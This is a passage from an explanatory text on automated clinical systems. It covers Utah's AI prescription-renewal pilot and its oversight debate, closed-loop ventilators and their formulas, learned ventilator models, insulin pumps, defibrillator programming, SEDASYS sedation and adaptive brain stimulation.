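The evidence before the launch was even weaker. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study by its own scientists, in which the software's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 per cent of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care consultations, and treating a sore throat is a different problem from renewing a heart drug that a patient has taken for six years. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the pilot began.

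The five-month figures also indicate what would change if physicians stopped reviewing renewals in advance. Of the 720 recommended renewals, the first physician would have held up 65. In the last phase, all 720 would go straight to the pharmacy, and physicians would later review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent, which would include about three to seven of those 65. Most of the 65 patients would probably come to no harm, but nobody would know which of them needed a blood test first.

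Like the retinal program, the software would act most independently when it finds nothing wrong. A physician takes over the renewals it refers and corrects any overcautious referrals. In the last phase, it would usually approve renewals without a physician's review, and most of its mistaken approvals would go uncorrected. If the main danger is that people keep taking a drug that no longer suits them, the arrangement is safe only if the software refers the right cases. Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would turn some of the 87 overcautious referrals into approvals. In choosing that setting, people at the company and in the state government would be deciding how much risk to accept.

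### The medical board's objection

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The letter is dated 20 April 2026, and the state cited that date in its reply the next day. The Associated Press mistakenly dated the letter to March, possibly because of the board's meeting that month, at which the head of the state's AI office had explained the pilot.

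Their main argument was that each renewal is itself a clinical decision, requiring a fresh assessment of the dose, the side effects, possible interactions with other drugs and whether the treatment still works. Without this assessment, patients may spend months or years on a drug that no longer suits them. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

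State officials refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It adds that the software had to show consistent safety before the next phase could begin.

This is a good answer for the first phase, but it relies on the physician, and the pilot is meant to test whether the physician can be removed. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the current review but objected to any plan to let AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complained that under such phased designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

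Two weeks later, in a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed the medical argument more directly. It conceded that the software could miss a good deal because it relies on pharmacy records and the patient's own answers. A full medical record might show failing kidneys, falling blood pressure, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's instruction to stop the drug. It might also show that someone taking an antidepressant has newly been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which could change whether the drug is suitable.

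But the office also asked what the software was replacing. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests and gives each one little attention. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) adds that many patients can't easily reach or afford a doctor, and that doctors usually renew prescriptions by email without pay. If the man in rural Utah would otherwise stop taking his lisinopril, a renewal by software may well be better for him.

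The comparison makes the strongest form of the board's position harder to defend, because if every renewal requires a full reassessment, many doctors are already failing to meet that standard. But the office admitted that the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. A pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine him, and past test results matter most in long-term treatment.

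The office proposed a compromise. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth appointment, but patients could refuse both. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the software would ask about signs of bleeding and send any "yes" to a physician, and patients would need regular visits and up-to-date blood tests. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. These proposals seem inconsistent with its claim, in the same memorandum, that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state says one drug has since been removed, which matches Fierce Healthcare's count of 191, but the Associated Press reported that several had been.

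The memorandum was clearer than the January announcement about who was deciding. It described Doctronic, acting through its AI and with physicians reviewing the results, as "exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. This attributes the judgment to the company rather than to the software or the reviewing physicians.

### Whether fully automatic renewal has begun

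In an Associated Press story on Utah's AI prescription pilot, Perrone wrote that human doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Drawing on that story, Constantin (2026) reported on 6 July 2026, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". This was planned but had not yet happened.

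About a month later, seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare described it as still in the first phase. Doctronic's other chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said that doctors were still in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work". So as of about August 2026, the system had not prescribed on its own, although it is the best-known example of autonomous AI prescribing. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October, and it allows one extension of up to 12 months.

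Even in the next phase, physicians would review every renewal soon after the software issues it, according to the agreement and the state's April letter, although Fierce Healthcare described this phase as a check on 10 per cent of cases. A physician who spots a problem the next morning could phone the patient, who might have taken one tablet by then. The large change would come in the last phase, when no physician would review the renewal for most patients.

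### What the figures support

Whether algorithms rarely act alone depends on what "act" means. If it means treating a patient, the two device studies are consistent with the claim, because nearly all the devices in the later study worked with images. But the studies can't establish it, because they left out devices without machine learning. If acting includes reaching a conclusion that takes effect without a clinician confirming it, the claim is false for the devices the FDA authorised in those years. Between a fifth and a third of them supplied such a decision, and about another quarter supplied information.

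Neither figure shows how many patients this happens to. That would require knowing, for each system, how many outputs it produced in a year, how many took effect before a clinician looked at them, how many a clinician looked at later, and how often the clinician disagreed. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires similar counts. Every month, the company must report how many renewals its software approved and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with the software. Clinics that use the retinal program and hospitals that use ChestLink could keep the same records.

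Anyone measuring this would also have to decide what to count. A ventilator that adjusted a patient's oxygen once a minute would act 1,440 times a day, as often as a retinal program that tested 1,440 people. A sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day for each patient, and most lead to no action. Counting outputs would make a single intensive-care unit look more automated than a national screening program. Counting patients would make more sense, and recording for each one whether a clinician could have stepped in before the software's output affected the patient's care.

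## Ventilators that adjust themselves

Some ventilators make small adjustments to treatment from one breath to the next, so nobody can intervene before each change. A well-studied example is INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop mode that the Swiss company Hamilton Medical offers on its intensive-care ventilators.

INTELLiVENT-ASV grew out of an older mode, adaptive support ventilation (ASV). In ASV, the clinician sets the minute volume, the amount of air that goes into the lungs each minute, and the ventilator works out how many breaths to divide it into. Hamilton Medical's *ASV quick guide* (2024) tells the clinician to test the patient's blood after 30 minutes, then raise the minute volume if carbon dioxide is too high or lower it if carbon dioxide is too low. INTELLiVENT-ASV makes that correction itself and also adjusts the oxygen.

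### What staff set and what the ventilator changes

Suppose a man with pneumonia needs a ventilator. He is 174 centimetres tall and so heavily sedated that he makes no effort to breathe. Staff enter his sex and height, and the ventilator calculates a predicted body weight of 70 kilograms. It doesn't use his actual weight because lung size depends mainly on height.

Staff also select any of three conditions that the patient has: acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs; brain injury; and chronic hypercapnia, in which carbon dioxide is always high. The selection changes the default targets. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of a large trial of this mode, lists the trial's defaults. For normal lungs, the targets are 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for carbon dioxide in exhaled air and 92 to 96 per cent for the blood's oxygen saturation. The oxygen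 range drops to 88 to 94 per cent for ARDS and rises to 95 to 99 per cent for brain injury. For chronic hypercapnia, the carbon dioxide range rises to 45 to 55 mmHg. Staff can shift these ranges for a particular patient.

Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV HAMILTON-C6* (2024) describes two controllers, which divide the work like this:

| | Ventilation controller | Oxygenation controller |
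|---|---|---|
| Staff set | Target range for exhaled carbon dioxide | Target range for oxygen saturation; lowest oxygen setting; highest and lowest PEEP |
| Sensor measures | Carbon dioxide in exhaled air | Oxygen saturation, through the skin |
| Ventilator changes | Minute volume, and with it the size and rate of breaths | Share of oxygen in the gas; PEEP |

PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths so that the air sacs don't collapse. Staff choose separately whether the ventilator or a clinician controls minute volume, PEEP and oxygen.

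If the man wakes enough to breathe for himself, the ventilator controls less of his breathing. According to Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT ASV faq troubleshooting quick guide*, the target minute volume becomes a guaranteed minimum, and the patient can breathe faster than the target rate. The ventilator still sets how much pressure supports each breath.

The mode can also test whether he is ready to come off the ventilator. It gradually reduces its support and, if staff have switched on automatic breathing trials, cuts the support to a minimum for about half an hour. If he starts to struggle, it ends the trial and restores the earlier support. By default, it starts trials only between 8 am and 8 pm, so a patient who becomes ready at 9 pm waits until 8 the next morning. Staff can change the hours, but if they never look at the setting, an engineer's default determines when the trial happens.

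### When staff take back control

Hamilton Medical leaves some patients' settings to clinicians from the start. The ventilator can't control PEEP automatically for a patient with a brain injury, or for one with chronic hypercapnia unless the patient also has ARDS. The manual tells staff not to use the ventilation controller during cardiac arrest, or when a lot of air is leaking from the lung through a fistula. It also tells them not to use the oxygenation controller if an abnormal form of haemoglobin or a dye in the blood would distort the sensor's readings. A clinician has to recognise most of these problems, because the ventilator can't diagnose them.

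In an early study, *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV) in ICU patients*, Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013) followed 100 patients in a French hospital for a total of 392 days on the ventilator. The protocol required staff to switch off the ventilation controller if, for example, a sedated patient's breaths became too large or the blood became dangerously acidic. They had to switch off the oxygenation controller if saturation stayed below 85 per cent for more than a minute.

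Both controllers ran for 95 per cent of the time, and at least one ran for the rest. No patient had to change to another mode for medical reasons. In two patients, staff switched off the ventilation controller for a day because the exhaled carbon dioxide had stopped reflecting the level in the blood. In seven others, the oxygen sensor gave a poor signal, usually because the patient was in shock. Staff set PEEP themselves in three patients, one of whom had a collapsed lung, and oxygen in one who was getting too much.

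In nine of these 13 cases, the problem was the sensors' limits, so a better formula would not have helped. The study suggests that the approach is feasible, but it had no comparison group, and at least one of the researchers worked for Hamilton Medical.

### How the ventilator picks a breathing rate

The man could get seven litres of air a minute as 10 breaths of 700 millilitres or 20 breaths of 350. Larger breaths take more work because they stretch the lungs further, but smaller, more frequent breaths waste more air because part of each breath gets no further than the windpipe and other airways, known as the dead space. If his dead space is 154 millilitres, he wastes about 1.5 litres a minute at 10 breaths and 3.1 litres at 20.

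In 1950 the physiologist Arthur Otis and colleagues, who were studying ordinary breathing, assumed that the brain looks for the rate that takes the least work. Jere Mead later simplified their equation. van der Staay and Chatburn (2018), in *Advanced modes of mechanical ventilation and optimal targeting schemes*, give the result, which with simpler symbols is:

f = (√(1 + 4π² × T × A / D) − 1) / (2π² × T)

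Here f is the number of breaths per second and D is the dead space in litres. A is the amount of air per second that gets past the dead space. T is the expiratory time constant, the time a relaxed patient takes to breathe out about 63 per cent of a breath. T is short when the lungs are stiff, because they spring back quickly, and longer when the airways are narrow, because they slow the air down.

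*Human versus Computer Controlled Selection of Ventilator Settings* (Mireles-Cabodevila, Diaz-Guzman and colleagues, 2012) gives a normal minute volume of 100 millilitres per kilogram, or 7 litres for a 70-kilogram man. It estimates dead space at 2.2 millilitres per kilogram, or 0.154 litres for the same man. Suppose T is 0.6 seconds, about the median for patients with normal lungs in the French study.

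A depends on the breathing rate, so the formula is solved by trying different rates until the result matches the rate entered. At 13.6 breaths a minute, the dead space takes up 2.1 of the 7 litres, which leaves an A of 4.9 litres a minute, or 0.0818 litres a second. The top of the fraction is then 2.68 and the bottom is 11.84. Dividing them gives 0.227 breaths a second, or 13.6 a minute. Each breath is therefore 515 millilitres, or 7.4 millilitres per kilogram of predicted weight.

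If his lungs stiffen and T falls to 0.3 seconds, the same formula gives 16.2 breaths a minute of about 430 millilitres each. If T is 1.2 seconds, it gives 10.9 breaths a minute of 640 millilitres each, or 9.1 millilitres per kilogram. The results were close to this for sedated patients in the French study who had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which narrows the airways. Their median T was 1.22 seconds, and the ventilator gave them a median of 9.9 millilitres per kilogram.

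Doctors usually aim for breaths of 6 to 8 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, because large breaths can injure the lungs. *Adaptive mechanical ventilation with automated minimization of mechanical power* notes that adaptive support ventilation (ASV) can exceed the recommended size, especially in patients whose lungs stretch easily. Mireles-Cabodevila and colleagues compared ASV on a lung simulator with the settings that 33 clinicians chose for five imaginary patients. The breath sizes were similar for four of them, but for the one with severe asthma, ASV gave breaths 55 per cent larger than the clinicians chose.

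So the breathing pattern that takes the least work may not be the one that does the least harm, and somebody has to choose what the ventilator should minimise. Van der Staay and Chatburn compare several possibilities. Applied to the man with pneumonia, with T at 0.6 seconds and the same 4.9 litres a minute getting past the dead space, three of them give quite different results:

| What the formula minimises | Breaths a minute | Size of each breath |
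|---|---|---|
| Work of breathing (Otis) | 13.6 | 515 mL |
| Average force of each breath (Mead) | 20.1 | 399 mL |
| Power used to stretch the lungs | 31.9 | 308 mL |

Moving from the top row to the middle one makes each breath 23 per cent smaller but increases the work of breathing by only about 5 per cent. The work formula therefore gives nearly the same result for both rows, although the difference in breath size might matter a good deal to an injured lung. Most of the research on breath size and mortality came after 1991, when Fleur Tehrani patented a ventilator design based on the work formula.

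INTELLiVENT-ASV also uses Mead's force formula, so it would not necessarily settle on exactly 13.6 breaths. According to *Evaluation of IntelliVent-ASV® and PS-SIMV Mode Using Ultrasound (US) Measurements* (Alay, Tatlisuluoglu and Turan, 2023), the ventilator uses this formula to keep down the pressure that drives each breath. For oxygen and PEEP, it uses an ARDS research network's tables, which pair levels of one with levels of the other.

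This is a controller made of equations, tables and limits, with no machine learning. Similar devices are much older than the current interest in AI. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) traces them to the 1950s, when researchers used feedback to control the carbon dioxide levels of patients in an iron lung.

### Whether the automation helps

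The first large randomised trial of this kind of ventilation, ACTiVE, took place in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 1,201 patients, about half of whom received INTELLiVENT-ASV. The main measure was how many of the first 28 days a patient spent alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 37 per cent of each group died within 28 days.

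The automated group had better "ventilation quality", meaning that pressures, breath sizes and gas levels were more often in a safe range. But according to The Bottom Line, the researchers had enough data to measure this in only 13 per cent of patients. Fewer patients in the automated group had severely low oxygen (16 per cent against 21 per cent) or needed rescue treatments such as lying face down (14 per cent against 20 per cent). Neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested.

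Matching the comparison group is a respectable result, because its staff followed a strict protocol and checked at least three times a day whether a patient could move to lighter support. The controller might do better against an overstretched night shift, although this trial can't show that.

The main measure also depends partly on when clinicians chose to take out the breathing tube, which the ventilator did not control in either group. The clinicians had criteria for this decision, but they knew which patients had the automated mode, and The Bottom Line found no data on how closely they followed the criteria. If the controller had a patient ready by midnight and the doctor removed the tube after the morning round, the trial would have counted the hours in between as time on the ventilator.

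A smaller trial suggests that the controller makes more difference when the patient isn't breathing independently. In *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, Buiteman-Kruizinga, Serpa Neto and colleagues (2024) gave 96 patients three hours each of automated and conventional ventilation. They measured mechanical power, the energy per minute that the ventilator transfers to the lungs and chest, because high values may injure the lungs. Automation made no clear difference overall or in patients who were breathing for themselves, but in patients who made no effort to breathe, the median was 16.9 joules a minute with automation and 19.0 without.

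Automation could still be worthwhile if it saved staff time. Bernardi, Bettex and colleagues (2024), in *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, cite several studies in which staff adjusted the ventilator by hand less often with INTELLiVENT-ASV. They point out that this doesn't necessarily mean less work, because staff also have to set up the mode, test blood and respond to alarms. They designed their own trial of 328 heart-surgery patients to answer this question, using the ventilator's software to record every manual change and alarm.

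A ventilator that needs fewer manual changes may also make changes a doctor would not have made. *A pilot prospective study on closed loop controlled ventilation and oxygenation* tested the controllers in children. In four patients, the ventilator raised PEEP in a way that the physician in charge did not consider usual practice. The increases weren't necessarily wrong, but the ventilator was doing more than making the physician's usual changes faster.

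*Five things every clinician should know about AI ethics in intensive care* (Shaw, Sethi and Block, 2020) describes an imaginary case from the Covid-19 pandemic. A doctor has just put a Covid patient on a ventilator, and every adjustment means going into the room in protective equipment, which is in short supply. The doctor wishes the ventilator could adjust itself, and has heard of a new AI system that might help it do so.

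Shaw and colleagues want the doctor to find out what information the system uses, whether it suits this patient, and whether it improves outcomes. They hold that clinicians remain ethically and legally responsible for treatment decisions, and should see working with AI as a partnership rather than a way to offload tasks. The questions are good, but the point about offloading doesn't fit this case. The doctor sensibly wants to hand over the adjustments because each visit uses up scarce equipment, and can do so while remaining responsible for that decision.

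INTELLiVENT-ASV, which the French hospital had used about ten years earlier, already did much of what the doctor wanted without AI. It mainly lacked a way to take blood-test results from the medical record.

### Ventilator software that learns

Researchers are trying to use patients' records to learn rules for setting ventilators. They mostly use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of past treatment instead of trying out actions on patients.

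*IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project whose software recommends six ventilator settings based on 26 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and blood acidity. The software learned from data on 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation.

The designers had to define good ventilation as a numerical score. For each hour, the software earns up to one point for keeping seven measurements within safe ranges and loses one point for the time spent on the ventilator. It gets a further reward based on how many days the patient later spent alive without the ventilator. The seven measurements have weights that add up to 12. Blood acidity has a weight of 2 and heart rate a weight of 1. Three overlapping measures of oxygen have a weight of 2 each, so oxygen makes up half of the total. Before the one-point deduction, an hour in which only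 the heart rate is out of range earns 11/12 of a point, and an hour in which only the three oxygen measures are out of range earns half a point.

People chose these weights with doctors' advice, and other doctors might reasonably have picked different ones. But the software learned from the records how a change in blood acidity should affect the breathing rate, without anyone writing a rule for it.

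In one version, the designers also limited the software to recommending the 1,870 combinations of settings that appeared in the records, out of 26,880 possible ones, because they assumed that doctors avoid dangerous combinations. This is a sensible precaution, but it excludes any good combination that no doctor had tried and, as Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge, still allows bad ones that doctors had used.

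Yousuf and colleagues estimated that all three versions of the software would have done better than the doctors in the records. The version with the best estimated results also departed furthest from what those doctors did, so the records were least informative about it. They expected clinicians to prefer the version that stayed closest to existing practice.

Such estimates can be unreliable. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested several learned systems on past records and then on 98 "digital twins", computer simulations of patients' hearts and lungs. An earlier system called DeepVent scored 0.79 on the records, above the 0.46 for doctors' recorded practice. On the simulated patients, it met the safety limits only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for doctors' practice.

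Yu and colleagues' own system met every limit in 48 per cent of cases, a lead of about four simulated patients out of 98. Their title refers to automated ventilation, but they present the software as a possible support tool for clinicians, and no patient had been treated with it.

IntelliLung only gives advice too. In *IntelliLung*, a short paper on a demonstration of the system, Huhle, Koch and colleagues describe how it updates its information about the patient every hour and shows recommendations that a clinician can accept or reject. Yousuf and colleagues write that "full agency and responsibility remain with the treating physician", but they concede that the recommendations may bias the physician's decisions.

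### One change in the night

Suppose INTELLiVENT-ASV is ventilating the man with pneumonia, and at two in the morning, with nobody else in the room, fluid builds up in his lungs. They stiffen, and T falls from 0.6 seconds to 0.3. The work formula alone would change the ventilator's setting from 13.6 breaths a minute of 515 millilitres each to 16.2 of about 430. The smaller breaths waste more air, so his carbon dioxide starts to rise. If it leaves the target range, the controller raises the minute volume. To get as much air past the dead space as before, he would need about 17 breaths a minute of 440 millilitres each.

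People who write about these machines use "decide" for the controller, the physician and the patient. Von Platen and colleagues write that the controller "automatically decides on the correct ventilator settings". Hamilton Medical says the physician is "responsible for deciding" which settings the mode manages and what ranges are acceptable. Mireles-Cabodevila and colleagues write that when a patient is breathing spontaneously on ASV, "the patient decides the tidal volume and respiratory rate".

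On the tool view, the physician decided during the evening round that the ventilator should keep the man's carbon dioxide between 35 and 45 mmHg. Engineers had decided that it should do so with as little work and force as possible, and the hospital had decided to buy it. The ventilator supports the tool view better than the learned model's sepsis score does, because people chose its rules as well as its target. But the physician may never have heard of Otis. If the man's family asks why the ventilator gave him 440 millilitres, a volume nobody chose for him, the physician can explain the target and the reasons for trusting the mode, but may have to ask the manufacturer about the rest.

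On the functional view, software decides only where it applies a rule that no person chose. People chose the controller's formulas and tables, so the controller did not decide anything, even though it acted alone. IntelliLung's software, by contrast, would have decided what to recommend, although the man's settings would have stayed the same until somebody accepted the recommendation. If a hospital connected that software directly to the ventilator, the software would also decide his treatment.

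The functional view implies that a machine can run a patient's breathing all night without deciding anything, while one that never touches the ventilator may decide something every hour. This is odd, and some people will take it as a reason to reject the view. Its defenders can reply that who chose a rule is a separate question from who checks its results, and that a hospital should worry about unchecked results even when the software decides nothing.

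The modest form of the view that people and algorithms decide together fits this case fairly well. The new settings depended on the physician's target, the engineers' formula and the stiffness of the man's lungs, and none of these alone would explain them. Staff and ventilator also respond to each other. In the French study, staff compared blood tests with the exhaled carbon dioxide and moved the target for sedated patients if the two differed by more than 5 mmHg. The ventilator then changed its settings to meet the new target. But a driver who corrects a cruise control that runs slightly fast does much the same, and few people would call the driver and the car a single decision-maker. Between rounds, the ventilator was responding only to the unconscious man's body.

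None of these accounts names anyone who considered why his lungs had stiffened. He may need a drug to remove the fluid, or a chest X-ray, and the controller can order neither. It may even make the problem harder to notice, because it compensates well enough to keep his carbon dioxide and oxygen looking normal. Staff can set an alert for when the ventilator's oxygen setting gets too high, but if the threshold is 60 per cent and he needs only 50, no alert sounds, and a doctor may not ask what has changed until the morning round.

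## Insulin pumps, defibrillators and automated anaesthesia

Ventilators are among the devices that change a patient's treatment without anyone approving each change. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices also covers machines that adjust drug infusions to keep blood pressure steady. According to the guidance, a benefit of such devices is that they can act when there is too little time for manual control. Some devices of this kind treat people at home, where the patient is often asleep and the nearest clinician may be miles away.

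### Insulin pumps that need the user's help

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much can leave someone confused or unconscious within hours. Doctors and nurses advise on the regimen, but the patient or a parent has traditionally chosen each dose.

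Automated systems take over part of the work of dosing insulin. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program on the pump or a phone works out how much insulin to give, and the pump delivers it under the skin. A new reading typically arrives every five minutes.

One common type of controller sets the insulin rate based on how far glucose is from the target, how much deviation has built up over time, and how fast glucose is changing. For example, two people might both have a reading of 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and a target of 120, but one person's glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute and the other's is falling at the same rate. A simplified controller that ignores the build-up over time might give 0.02 units an hour for each mg/dL above the target, then add 0.5 units an hour for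 each mg/dL per minute that glucose is rising, or subtract the same amount if it is falling. The first person would get 2.2 units an hour and the second would get 0.2.

Most commercial systems are "hybrid", meaning they adjust insulin by themselves between meals and overnight but rely on the user to announce meals. Insulin enters the blood slowly from under the skin, so a controller that responds to a meal only when glucose starts to rise acts too late. The user therefore estimates the carbohydrate in the meal and enters it. If the pump is set to give one unit per 10 grams, a 60-gram lunch calls for six units, but a user who mistakenly enters 40 grams gets four. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of systems that work without meal announcements, notes that people often misjudge or forget these entries.

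Control-IQ is a hybrid system from the American company Tandem. The version that Boughton and Hovorka reviewed had a fixed daytime glucose target of about 112 to 160 mg/dL and did not learn from its user. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of it with 168 people aged 14 to 71. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ and stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group, which had a pump and a sensor but no closed loop. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Nobody had a serious episode of low glucose, but one person using the closed loop developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin.

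Automation also helps people with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025), which Tandem funded, followed 319 adults for 13 weeks. Time in the same range rose from 48 to 64 per cent with automation, and from 51 to 52 per cent without it.

### A pump that works out the doses itself

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, needs much less input from its user. At the start, the user enters their body weight and can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL. At lunch, the user reports only whether the meal is "usual for me", "more" or "less". The device estimates the insulin needed, gives about three-quarters of it at once and adjusts later doses as glucose rises or falls. Nobody can set a dose manually on the pump.

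*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) describes the iLet as a device that "makes all dose decisions". In the trial, 219 people used the iLet for 13 weeks and 107 continued their usual treatment. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the iLet and stayed at 7.7 per cent without it. The iLet group had 10 episodes of low glucose so severe that the person needed someone else's help (17.7 per 100 people per year), and the comparison group had three (10.8). The difference in rates could easily be due to chance.

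Users still had to recognise when the tube or needle that carries insulin under the skin had failed, and replace it. Such failures caused nearly all of the 214 episodes of high glucose reported in the iLet group. (The comparison group didn't have to report these failures, so the trial can't show whether they were more common in the iLet group.) Two children needed a separate long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high even when the iLet was giving the maximum its algorithms allowed.

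The iLet's user can't overrule individual doses, but someone who understands the software can alter all the early ones by entering a false weight. According to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*, the device starts from an estimate that a person needs 0.6 units per kilogram a day, which is 42 units for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. For people switching to double-strength insulin, the paper recommends resetting the device and entering half their weight. With 35 kilograms entered, the estimate falls to 21 units, and because each is twice as strong, the person gets the equivalent of 42.

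Developers are now trying to remove meal announcements altogether. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a first trial of Medtronic's MiniMed Vivera algorithm in 24 adults. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 82.3 per cent of the time when they announced every meal and 73.8 per cent when they announced none, a difference of about two hours a day. The participants already had good control of their diabetes, so others may do worse.

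In October 2026 the charity Breakthrough T1D published a definition of a "fully closed-loop" insulin system, which must work without requiring users to announce meals or exercise (summarised in Isaacs, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). By this definition the iLet is not fully closed-loop, even though it works out every dose it gives.

### Shocks that nobody could approve in time

An implantable defibrillator gives people even less chance to intervene. It sits under the skin of the chest and monitors the heart's electrical signals. If it detects a dangerously fast rhythm, it can try to interrupt that rhythm with rapid pacing or deliver a shock. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping and the patient passes out within seconds, so requiring a doctor to approve each shock would defeat the purpose of the device. A cardiologist sets the heart rates and delays at which treatment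 starts, and can change them later. The patient usually can't stop an impending shock.

Implantable defibrillators sometimes shock patients by mistake, and the patient may be awake when it happens. In *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks in MADIT II*, Daubert and colleagues (2008) examined 719 people with defibrillators and found that 11.5 per cent had received at least one shock for a heart rhythm that didn't require one. Inappropriate shocks made up 184 of the 590 shock episodes, or 31 per cent. The most common cause was atrial fibrillation, which can make the heart race without being immediately life-threatening.

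How often this happens depends heavily on the settings. *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss et al., 2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device. The table gives the delay before the device treats a rhythm it classifies as dangerous.

| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
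| 185 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 210 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 260 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

A man whose heart races at 185 beats a minute for 30 seconds could get treatment under the conventional settings but not under the other two. Compared with conventional programming, high-rate programming cut the rate of first inappropriate treatments by 79 per cent and the death rate by 55 per cent. This is good evidence for the tool view, because the settings people chose had a large effect on what the devices did and apparently on survival.

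### Automated anaesthesia and the failure of SEDASYS

Some closed-loop anaesthesia systems adjust the anaesthetic gas according to how much of it the patient breathes out. Others use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to adjust an infusion of the anaesthetic propofol. An anaesthetist chooses the target and normally stays in the room, ready to take over. The anaesthesiologist Neil Anand wrote in *The role and pitfalls of health care artificial intelligence algorithms* (2024) that AI in health care was less widespread than one might expect, and blamed a shortage of data and computing power.

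Johnson & Johnson developed SEDASYS to give propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations without an anaesthetist running the infusion. It monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and checked whether the patient squeezed a handset when prompted. The clinical team set the infusion rate. SEDASYS could reduce or stop the drug by itself if the patient seemed too deeply sedated, but only a person could increase the rate.

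*Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy* (Pambianco et al., 2011) compared the SEDASYS sedation machine with the usual sedatives in 1,000 patients. A measure of low oxygen that combines how far the level falls with how long it stays down averaged 23.6 with SEDASYS and 88.0 with the usual drugs. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010 and approved it in 2013, but only for fairly healthy adults and with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. Many anaesthetists had opposed the machine. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 after poor sales.

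So a machine can do well in a trial and be approved, yet still be used on very few people. Sales may have suffered because a hospital saves less money by using the machine if it must still keep an anaesthesia professional nearby.

### Adaptive brain stimulation

Surgeons can implant electrodes deep in the brain to ease the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Conventional stimulation stays at the strength a clinician sets. Adaptive stimulation changes the strength in response to brain signals, usually beta waves, which tend to be stronger when the patient is slow and stiff.

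Clinicians choose the signal, the thresholds and the limits on the current. For example, if a patient's beta signal ranges from 0 to 100 and the thresholds are 20 and 80, the device increases stimulation when the signal is above 80, reduces it when the signal is below 20 and otherwise holds it steady. This version adjusts over a few minutes. A faster one has a single threshold and responds to bursts that last more than half a second. Movement or the heart's electrical activity can contaminate the signal and cause the wrong adjustment.

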